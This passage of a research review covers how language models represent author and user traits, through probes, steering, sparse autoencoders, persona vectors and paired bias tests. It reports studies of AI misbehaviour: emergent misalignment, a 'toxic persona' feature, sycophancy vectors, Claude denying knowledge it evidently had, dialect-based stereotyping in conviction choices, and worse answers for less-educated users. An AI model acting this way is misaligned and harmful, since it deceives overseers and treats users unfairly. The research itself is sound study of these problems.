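Baumann and colleagues found that correction greatly reduced false findings but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that added a model's labels, though about 20% of the conclusions from human labels alone were still wrong. The example showed a gain from adding a model's labels, but that gain depends on a good λ, which researchers have to estimate from the same small sample. A model's labels seem most useful when people can label only a few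 texts.

These methods correct the total but leave the individual labels unchanged. In the example, about 1,430 of the 4,000 texts labelled "against" are still wrong, and the calculation doesn't show which ones, so it doesn't help anyone profile the writer of a single post.

The result is also only as accurate as the human labels. If party names should not affect the answer, the coders shouldn't see them, since people react to some of them too. If the question is what the writers believe, researchers would need survey answers from a random sample of them instead of coders' labels. Such answers are hard to get because many people will not take part.

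## Finding information about the author inside a model

A model's answers don't always show what it has inferred about a writer, as when Claude named Stevens while denying that it knew him. So researchers also look for the information in the model's internal numbers, then change those numbers to see whether the output changes. They have found that the traits of simulated users and politicians are easy to read from these numbers, and that changing the numbers changes what the model writes. It is less clear whether the numbers represent a person or only a topic or a stereotype.

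### Linear probes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, the list has 5,120 entries. A linear probe turns such a list into a probability:

p(trait) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b is added to this sum, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6. The total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, which σ converts to a 73% probability that the author has the trait.

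To train a probe, researchers run texts by people with known traits through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. They then use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict the traits from these activations, leaving the model unchanged. They test the probe on people who were not in the training set. To predict a number, such as an ideology score, they leave out the logistic function σ so that the probe outputs the score directly.

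A model has dozens of layers, each with many attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. If a researcher tries a probe on every head and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the head using one set of people and measuring the probe's accuracy on another.

### What a high score can mean

A probe with thousands of weights may memorise its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, called a control task. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the model has no reason to represent them. A probe that predicts them well is therefore learning them itself, and its score on the real task is less trustworthy.

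A similar check for traits is to shuffle the labels among the examples. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares its probes for social categories with four probes trained on shuffled labels. For several combinations of model and language, the sexual orientation probes scored hardly better than the shuffled versions.

Shuffling can't detect a probe that relies on giveaway words. If every hospital worker in the training set writes about patients, the probe may learn only to recognise that subject. Testing it on hospital workers who are writing about gardening would expose the mistake. Another check is to train a classifier on word counts from the same texts, with no language model involved. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls that classifier's score the floor and measures how much of the remaining gap the probe closes:

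share of the gap = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Comparing a probe's score with the floor and ceiling supports some well-known claims. For the model trained on Othello moves, the floor was 81%, scored by a method that used who had placed each disc but ignored later flips. A linear probe for whose disc was on each square scored 98.6%, which closes more than 90% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

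Even a probe that passes all these checks may have found information that the model doesn't use. Activations are calculated from the text, so they can retain details that never affect the output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B. Its prompts ended with a man's or a woman's name, and a probe identified the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but changing the name had no effect on the model's answers. Phrasing associated with women or men was easier to detect in the activations, and it did affect the answers.

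### Steering and patching

Steering tests whether a pattern in the activations can affect the output. Researchers choose a list of numbers v, often the probe's own weights, and add it to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. In the example above, adding w with α = 1 raises the total from 1.0 to 2.89 and the probe's answer from 73% to 95%. This increase follows directly from the arithmetic. The experiment tests whether the rest of the model, working from the changed activations, writes as it would for a different person.

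If it does, the direction can influence the output. But the model may not rely on that direction in normal use, because a large α can create activations that no real text would produce. Patching reduces this problem by copying in activations from the model's run on another real text.

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) used patching on small models trained to recognise passages written by the same team of researchers. The models had the same starting point and training data but compared passages in different ways. One that compared them token by token found 48.5% of the matching passages in its top 20 results, while one that first averaged all the tokens found 12.1%. Probes for word length, punctuation and other features of style did about equally well on both, so missing information did not explain the gap. Patching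 showed that the authorship signal had settled by the early to middle layers in the averaging model, but only in later layers in the token-by-token model.

### A dashboard that shows the chatbot's user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes and steering to study how a chatbot represents its user. They could not easily find real conversations with labelled users, so they prompted GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write conversations that reflected a given attribute. This produced 13,900 conversations, each labelled for age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status. GPT-4's classifications matched the assigned labels for 88% of the conversations about age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but GPT-4 often could not identify a user's education.

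The researchers then trained two sets of probes on Llama-2-Chat 13B. For the reading probes, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and took the activations at the end of that phrase. For the steering probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message. The table compares both sets with word-count classifiers that Garg later trained on the same conversations.

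| Attribute | Reading probe | Steering probe | Word counts | Word counts, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | no data | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% | 97% |

The probes' accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they were not simply picking up the raw text. But word counts predicted the invented users' traits about as well, because the users' messages revealed those traits, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence of a user model. The word counts were less accurate on users invented by a different model, which suggests that some of the clues were habits of GPT-3.5. As Garg notes, none of this shows that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model, because these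 conversations can't settle the question.

The steering results are better evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards two contrasting groups and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its group. GPT-4 was right for 93–100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers pushed the activations equally far along the reading probes' directions, it was right for 80–93%, so the direction of the push mattered as well as its size. In one case, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

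GPT-4 could match the answers only by using its own associations about what suits a woman or a teenager. The experiment therefore shows that these directions control content associated with a group, and that content may be stereotypical.

The researchers also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings beside the chat and let people change them. They tried it with 19 participants, who asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings matched what participants had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. This is weak evidence that the probes work on real people, because all 19 participants had degrees and 17 were aged 18 to 34. If the other two were under 65, always answering "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time, though nobody could have known in advance to give those answers.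 Averaged over all turns, accuracy was lower for women (59%) than for men (70%).

The readings often matched the chatbot's behaviour even when they were wrong about the person. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. When a participant who had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to 8 days. Nearly half of the participants found some biased answers. Several were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's assumptions about them, but participants overall strongly wanted to see the user model, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average.

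### A left–right direction

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political ideology in three open models of about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2-Chat, Mistral and Vicuna. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president). The prompt gave the politician's name but nothing the politician had written. They recorded the activations of every attention head (1,024 of them in Llama-2-Chat) just before the statement began, and trained a probe on each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on votes in Congress.

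The most predictive heads were mainly in the middle layers. In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores of politicians not used for training. Non-linear probes did hardly any better, so the researchers call the representation linear. Shuffling the scores lowered the correlation to about 0.15, so memorisation can't explain the result.

However, party membership could explain most of this correlation. If a probe separated two parties of equal size perfectly but ranked the members within each party at random, its rank correlation would be 0.75. To reach 0.85, it would also need a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The heads therefore seem to contain some information about differences between members of the same party, but much less than the overall correlation suggests.

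The models might also have memorised the published DW-NOMINATE scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues had the models write statements as if from 400 US news outlets, which have no such scores. Without retraining, the probes on the 32 best heads predicted the outlets' political slant, as rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, with correlations of 0.80 for Llama-2-Chat, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. The probes evidently detected something that applies to both politicians and news outlets, though it could still be the reputation attached to a name.

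For the steering test, the researchers asked the models for statements on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and climate change, and pushed the best heads to the left or right at every token. This produced 1,134 essays. GPT-4o rated their slant; its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. A stronger push to the right produced more conservative essays in all three models. The correlation between strength and slant reached 0.61 for Llama-2-Chat and just under 0.4 for the other two. It was highest on immigration and abortion. Above a certain strength, the text became incoherent.

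Steering also worked on events that happened after Llama-2-Chat's training data ended, such as the 2023 US car workers' strike. The model could not have memorised opinions about those events, so the direction seems general enough to apply to new subjects.

The prompts in these experiments named the voice the model should write in, so the results don't show that the same heads respond to the politics of an unnamed writer whose post the model is reading. Kim and colleagues took a first look at text without a named voice by running the probes on essays as the models wrote them. The readings moved to the left at a passage saying that supporters of immigration see many benefits in it, and to the right at one saying that immigration can cause problems. A neutral author could write both passages in one essay, so the probes may follow the slant of the current sentence more than the author's views.

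### Which layers represent a persona

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) compared 14 personas, including conservatives, utilitarians and extraverts. They gave three models short statements written by a language model, some matching a persona and some not, and measured how far apart the two groups' activations were at each layer. The groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. Raw distances can grow because the activations get larger, but a measure that ignores scale also rose. On this measure, where 1 means complete separation, the five personality traits in Llama 3 8B went from 0.50–0.64 in an early layer to about 0.80 in the last.

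Political personas were more distinct from each other than ethical ones. In the last layer, 2.1–5.5% of activations were unique to each political persona, compared with 0.4–1.4% for each ethical persona. All five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the activations.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) likewise found that when a prompt told models to take a liberal or conservative viewpoint, their representations of common English words shifted consistently only in the second half of the layers. But Kim and colleagues could steer models by changing the early and middle layers, and had almost no effect when they changed the middle to last layers. The layers where personas are easiest to tell apart are therefore not necessarily the ones where a change has the most effect, possibly because few layers remain to act on a late change. The three studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison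 is rough.

Different traits may also need separate tests, because a method that works for politics or education may fail for race. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that one head, out of 1,024, tracked how the opinions of real demographic groups differ. The researchers chose the head before scoring it. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.67 for six combinations of traits, such as age with party and education with income. The head tracked race only weakly, and the model's representation of race changed with the wording.

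### A person, a topic or a stereotype

All of these results could hold even if the model doesn't represent a person. The "woman" direction in Llama-2-Chat might represent dresses and childcare, and the "conservative" direction might represent border security. Such a direction would still be easy to read and would steer the output. It would also usually classify real people correctly, as long as they wrote about the expected subjects.

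Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. In the small model tested in *It's How You Ask*, the phrasing changed the answers but the name at the end did not. In that model, at least, someone who signs as Mary but writes in a style associated with men would get the answers that go with the style. Cintas and colleagues found that 25% of the activations that marked their example political persona also marked politics as a whole, so part of the persona's pattern reflected the topic of politics. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up separate concepts.

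Real conversations are a better test than invented ones, because nobody wrote them to display a trait. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used two collections of real conversations to train probes on versions of Gemma and Llama. In some of the later layers, the probes beat random guessing and the majority-class baseline for nearly all datasets. But many of the probes only had to separate widely different groups, such as people aged 18–24 and people over 55. Those groups probably discuss different things with a chatbot, and neither baseline would reveal that. A baseline using word counts from the same conversations would be more informative.

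The best evidence against a purely topical explanation comes from Kulumba and colleagues. In 48 of their tests, a model had to match a passage to one by the same team in a different academic field, while the wrong answer came from the same field as the original, so relying on topic would favour the wrong answer. The model that compared tokens chose correctly in 46 cases and the averaging model in 42. The passages came from only ten teams, and the researchers had trained these models specifically to recognise authorship, so the result is better evidence of what is possible than of what a chatbot does by default.

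No experiment here applies the same control to age, gender or politics. Researchers could train a probe on ordinary writers, then test it on people whose subject or style is unusual for their group, like the 17-year-old whose formal answer several models attributed to an adult. If the probe classified the teenager as an adult, and steering the model along the probe's direction changed its replies, the model would be using a stereotype of adult writing. The teenager would then get replies meant for an adult.

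### Fingerprints from sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only traits that someone thought to label. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025) proposes a way to study everything a model infers about an author at once. "Truesight" is a nickname for the ability to recognise authors or their traits. The method uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that convert a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as San Francisco. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) already proposes using such lists to analyse large collections of text, for example to find biases in training data.

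Gwern suggests collecting one author's texts on many topics and keeping only the features that stay active throughout, which should describe the author more than any one topic. Researchers could then fix those features in place while the model predicts text by a second author. The increase in prediction error would measure how much knowing the author improves prediction, perhaps by 0.01 bits per character on social media. Telling the model the second author's age, sex and location should reverse part of that increase, and the size of the reversal would show how much of the model's inference those facts account for. Researchers could also ask the model questions such as "where are you from?" while the features are fixed, and treat the reply as its best guess about the author.

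This proposal has no results and would need controls. A person's fingerprint would also include any subject they mention in every post. Fixing any set of features could also make predictions worse just by disrupting the model, so a fair comparison would fix the correct author's features in the same way and count only the difference between the two results.

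## Testing whether a truthful persona controls a model's answers

Language models learn from text that mixes facts and falsehoods without labelling either, yet probes can often detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models get this ability from modelling authors. Their experiments show that something broader than individual facts affects how truthfully a model answers, but it is less clear that it is a representation of a group of authors.

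The hypothesis adds a level to the mixture of authors. A persona λ generates authors, and each author θ, with particular beliefs and a particular style, generates texts x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ), x ~ p(x | θ)

The BBC and the *New York Times* would share a persona because they agree on many facts and write in similar ways. InfoWars, a conspiracy site, would belong to a different one. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that fits what most experts in a field accept. They define untruthful text as plausible errors that people have put online, which excludes errors that a model makes up itself.

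The extra level matters because no author writes about everything. Suppose a model has learned from articles about vaccines that a certain kind of author tends to be right. If a text about earthquakes seems to come from the same kind of author, the model can expect it to be right too, even if none of the vaccine writers mentioned earthquakes. Joshi and colleagues argue that this works only if truthful authors share recognisable features.

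### Predicting a false answer from the question

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Joshi and colleagues gave these questions to Alpaca, an early assistant that Stanford researchers built from Meta's first Llama model. A second model, trained to grade TruthfulQA answers, marked each reply as truthful or not. Joshi and colleagues then trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the grade from Alpaca's activations as it read each question, before it answered.

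The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%. Probes did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, and improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. Including the finished answer helped only slightly.

The amount of information is modest. Joshi and colleagues report that the probes were up to about 70% accurate. In their next experiment, only 39% of Alpaca's answers were truthful. If that rate holds for all the questions, always predicting "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time.

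The probe may also have detected hard questions instead of a persona. The researchers checked whether it relied on topic, and it beat guessing in five of the six largest categories. This doesn't rule out difficulty, because each category can contain both easy and hard questions. The probe worked better for economics than for stereotypes, which suggested to the researchers that there may be several smaller clusters of truthful authors.

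### Fine-tuning on true or false answers

To test whether a persona controls the answers, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and another on false answers. They tested both on the other 164 questions. The training and test questions covered unrelated facts so, for example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality wouldn't help a model answer a question about weather and climate.

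| Alpaca fine-tuned on | Truthful on TruthfulQA, model's grades | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human ratings | Truthful on BIG-bench misconceptions, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Fine-tuning Alpaca on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets, did not make it more truthful, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise from 39% to 74%. The researchers also rated answers themselves. They gave lower scores than the grading model throughout but still found a rise of 26 percentage points, well outside the margins of error of about 7 points either way.

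Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four-fifths. Even 20 examples in the prompt helped substantially, though 10 did not. Joshi and colleagues think so few examples were enough because Alpaca already had a truthful persona and only had to switch to it.

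The BIG-bench result is much weaker. It uses 83 questions that the researchers made from a separate list of misconceptions, after removing topics that also appear in TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the score by 5 points, or about four questions, which may be due to chance because the margins of error are more than 10 points either way. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the score much more, to 31%, so the evidence that untruthfulness carries over to a new dataset is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

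### An invented world of arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues could not change what Alpaca had read in pretraining, so they built a small world where they controlled all the text:

1. They invented operators with two possible meanings each and chose one meaning at random to count as true. If the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, the true value of 3 op 2 is 5 and the false value is 1.
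2. They invented authors, called agents. A truthful agent uses an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.
3. They wrote equations with the agent's name in front, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5".
4. They trained a small network from scratch to predict these equations.

The main experiment had seven agents and four operators. Agents D to G never used the fourth operator in training, and the network had to predict how they would use it. The researchers compared two sets of training data that differed only in agents A, B and C. For each agent and operator, the table shows ✓ for mostly true, ✗ for mostly false or ? for unseen.

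| Agent | Data with a truthful group | Data without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | ✓✓✓✓ | ✓✓✗✗ |
| B | ✓✓✓✓ | ✗✗✓✓ |
| C | ✗✗✗✗ | ✗✓✗✓ |
| D | ✗✗✗? | ✗✗✗? |
| E | ✗✗✓? | ✗✗✓? |
| F | ✗✓✓? | ✗✓✓? |
| G | ✓✓✓? | ✓✓✓? |

With a truthful group in the data, the network predicted true answers from G and false ones from D. Its predictions for E and F varied more from run to run. Without a truthful group there was no clear pattern, and the network tended to predict false answers even from G. The agent most like G was A, which behaves like G on the first two operators but gets the fourth wrong. In a related experiment, probes predicted the truth of the network's next answer better when the data contained a truthful group.

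These results support the claim that a model can extend truthfulness to a new subject only if truthful authors resemble one another. But the network could behave this way without a concept of truth. Because the researchers chose the true meanings at random, swapping the words "true" and "false" would give the same kind of data. The network learned which agents agree with each other. On the internet, people who believe the same conspiracy theory also agree with each other, just as accurate sources mostly do. The agents also came with names, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so the network never had to work out from a text what kind of author wrote it.

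They also left open whether truth might be simpler to learn than falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with 50% for a model that only copied frequencies. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution usually had no advantage. Authors who are all wrong in the same way may therefore be as easy to learn as authors who are right.

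Joshi and colleagues also examined how their network produced its answers. Even when it was completing an equation by the untruthful agent D, a probe could read a digit of the true answer from its activations with 93% accuracy, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operator. For the truthful agent G, another probe read the false answer with 79% accuracy, compared with 24%. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that matches the agent. If large models do this too, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they output.

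### Truth, style or a habit of saying no

Joshi and colleagues say their experiments show only that some features let a model group truthful authors. Without knowing what these features are, they write, it is hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truth is. They think the probe on Alpaca's questions probably picked up style or false presuppositions.

Style is a plausible cue for truth because encyclopedias are formal and mostly accurate. A model that only recognised formal writing would therefore appear to recognise truth. However, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that a small network could learn to separate true from false without stylistic cues. Each training text contained only two statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality, and either both were correct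 or both were random. The network first memorised the facts, then developed a direction in its activations that separated true texts from false ones. It used this direction to adjust its confidence in the second statement.

With many possible answers, knowing whether a text is truthful reduces the loss on the second statement by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of true texts. This is 1 bit if half of the texts are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. The incentive also disappears if falsehoods don't cluster in the same texts. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues used labelled news articles and found that two events from the same article both had the label "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. That is weak evidence about untruthful authors, because such labels mark events that an article describes as not having happened. An accurate report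 of two cancelled meetings would count.

A false presupposition is something untrue that a question takes for granted, as in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" *CREPE* (2022) found false presuppositions in 25% of questions on online forums. A model might associate such a question with conspiracy sites and answer the way they do, as the persona hypothesis predicts. But a probe could detect the presupposition even if the model doesn't represent an author.

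Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the right answer. Fine-tuning on the true answers may therefore have taught Alpaca to deny things. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, but only 6% of the false ones do. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could tell true answers from false ones with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions, using six surface features, mainly the number of negations.

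Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers on several models' representations of TruthfulQA answers and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedging. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After they removed the question pairs that most reinforced the surface pattern, it scored 45%. These classifiers judged answers instead of writing them, so the result shows what classifiers can learn from TruthfulQA but doesn't establish what Alpaca learned.

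Most of Joshi and colleagues' checks don't rule out the possibility that the model learned a habit of saying no. That habit would work just as well on categories left out of the fine-tuning, and a model could learn it from a few examples. The TriviaQA and MS MARCO controls account for practice at answering questions, but probably not for practice at saying no. The small gain on BIG-bench may be due to chance, so it doesn't rule out the habit either.

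A better test would also include questions with true presuppositions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) lists several datasets that contain questions with true presuppositions and questions with false ones. One includes a question about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. A model that had only learned to object would handle that question well but would also object to sensible ones.

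Joshi and colleagues say their definition of a persona is general enough to cover other explanations, such as a model learning from the verdicts of fact-checking sites. Even a habit of denying claims could count as a persona, that of a debunker. This breadth makes the truthful-persona hypothesis hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance which authors share the persona and what they have in common.

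### From authors to the assistant's character

More recent research mostly uses "persona" to mean the character a model adopts, not a group of authors it has read. The two meanings are close for a pretrained model, because it continues a text in the voice of whoever seems to be writing. They should differ for an assistant, which should recognise the writer of the Edinburgh post as an exasperated hospital worker but not adopt that character itself.

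Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) studies the character a model adopts. The researchers prompted two small open models to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (insincere flattery), and then its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses. Adding the "evil" vector to a model's activations made it suggest unethical acts. The vector was also active before an evil response began, much as Joshi and colleagues' probe could predict a false answer from the question.

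Training the models on wrong answers to maths problems made them more evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. This change is broader than the one in Alpaca, which Joshi and colleagues tested only for truthfulness. But the vectors come from the models' own responses, so they don't show that a model represents the people whose writing it reads.

Two other studies connect the assistant's character to people in text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted persona vectors from unfinished versions of OLMo-3, an open model. Because these versions could not yet follow instructions, the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model continue the story. They extracted usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished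 assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about people took on traits of the characters they resembled. Both results suggest that a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for characters in a text and for its own behaviour, but they concern characters rather than authors.

The best evidence for something like an author latent comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

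To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then steered with each one. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect on misalignment. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions. In human-written text, this feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

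So the same feature responds to a kind of speaker in ordinary text and changes how the assistant behaves, which is roughly what Joshi and colleagues predict. But it responds to the voice in the text, so a historian's account that quotes a war criminal could activate it. It also isn't the opposite of a truthful persona, because steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire, however, could produce factual errors. A model may therefore have several characters that say false things for different reasons.

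### Does a role change what the model represents as true?

A persona could control a model's answers without changing what the model represents as true. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should say that light travels through the aether, a substance that physicists then believed filled space. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether the model also represents this claim as true. The researchers told or trained the model to be Darwin, so the test concerns only an adopted character.

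The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical personas. For each persona, it compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. A probe trained on simple true and false statements scored each statement on a scale where known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1.

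The table compares three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from 300 questions answered in character. The second, Open Character Training, is more thorough and also trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character. The last row shows a model with emergent misalignment, which the researchers tested on a different set of false statements, such as denials of historical atrocities.

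| Training | Rise in probe score for the false beliefs | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on in-character answers identified itself as the right person 98% of the time, but it rarely defended that person's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues report that when a user said many experts disagreed about the aether, "Darwin" replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The role still had some effect, because the model defended only 0.5% of the false statements the person would have rejected.

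Prompting alone also changed what the model said but barely changed the probe's readings. Open Character Training went further, making the model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The probe may measure how plausible or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes. Its scores helped only slightly in predicting which individual claims a model would defend.

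*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a contrary result. Telling the model Gemma to be a liar reversed a probe's scores for true and false statements, with a smaller effect on Qwen. If that probe measures preferences, as the title suggests, its scores may reflect which statements the liar favours rather than which ones the model represents as true.

The role-play results fit what Joshi and colleagues found in their arithmetic network, which kept the true answer available even when it was about to give the false one. But the role-play results don't show what happened to Alpaca, whose untruthful copy was fine-tuned on about 650 false answers. That training is more like the kind that produces emergent misalignment than like role-playing Darwin. It may have changed which persona Alpaca adopted or what Alpaca represented as true, and Joshi and colleagues report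 no probes of the fine-tuned copies that could distinguish these possibilities.

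## Testing whether answers depend on who the user seems to be

In a chat, a model may infer the user's traits, and the inference could change its answer. Researchers check for this with a paired test, in which they send the same request twice, change only a clue about who is asking, and compare the replies. Vallejo Vera and Driggers used this design when they changed the party name on a manifesto statement. Replies vary between runs, so researchers have to repeat each version many times.

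The clue to a user's identity can be stated, such as "I'm a nurse", or implied, such as a dialect, a first name or a hobby. A user who states a fact may want the model to use it, but one who just writes a Scots word like "cannae" hasn't asked the model to take their background into account. Experiments on dialect show that a model can also treat the two kinds of clue in opposite ways.

### Dialect prejudice

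Linguists have long played recordings in two dialects to listeners and asked them what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method to text. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. A second version used unpaired tweets, and the published results combine the two.

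GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly to the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A test that only stated the person's race would not have detected this prejudice.

The dialect also affected decisions. The models associated its speakers more with jobs such as cook and guard and less with jobs such as professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The tweets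 had nothing to do with the crimes, so the experiment shows an association but doesn't show how a model would judge a real case file.

Among the 12 models, which date from 2019 to 2023, larger ones predicted text in African American English better but had stronger stereotypes about its speakers. Training on human feedback, which GPT-3.5 received and GPT-3 did not, improved the model's open associations with African Americans but had no clear effect on its associations with the dialect.

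Newer models still react to dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six of them label a post's sentiment differently after it is translated from African American English into standard English. Because translation can slightly change a post's meaning, the researchers also translated the standard version back and kept only the posts whose two African American English versions got the same label. Depending on the model, 13–48% of these posts got a different label in standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger bias when a model compares two texts directly than when it rates each alone, which is a concern for anyone using a model to rank applicants.

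### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

In the dialect experiments, the models judged a speaker. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) instead tested their replies to a user, by putting a short user biography before multiple-choice questions. One experiment paired biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language but different levels of education. The table shows the share of 1,000 school science questions that each model answered correctly.

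| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
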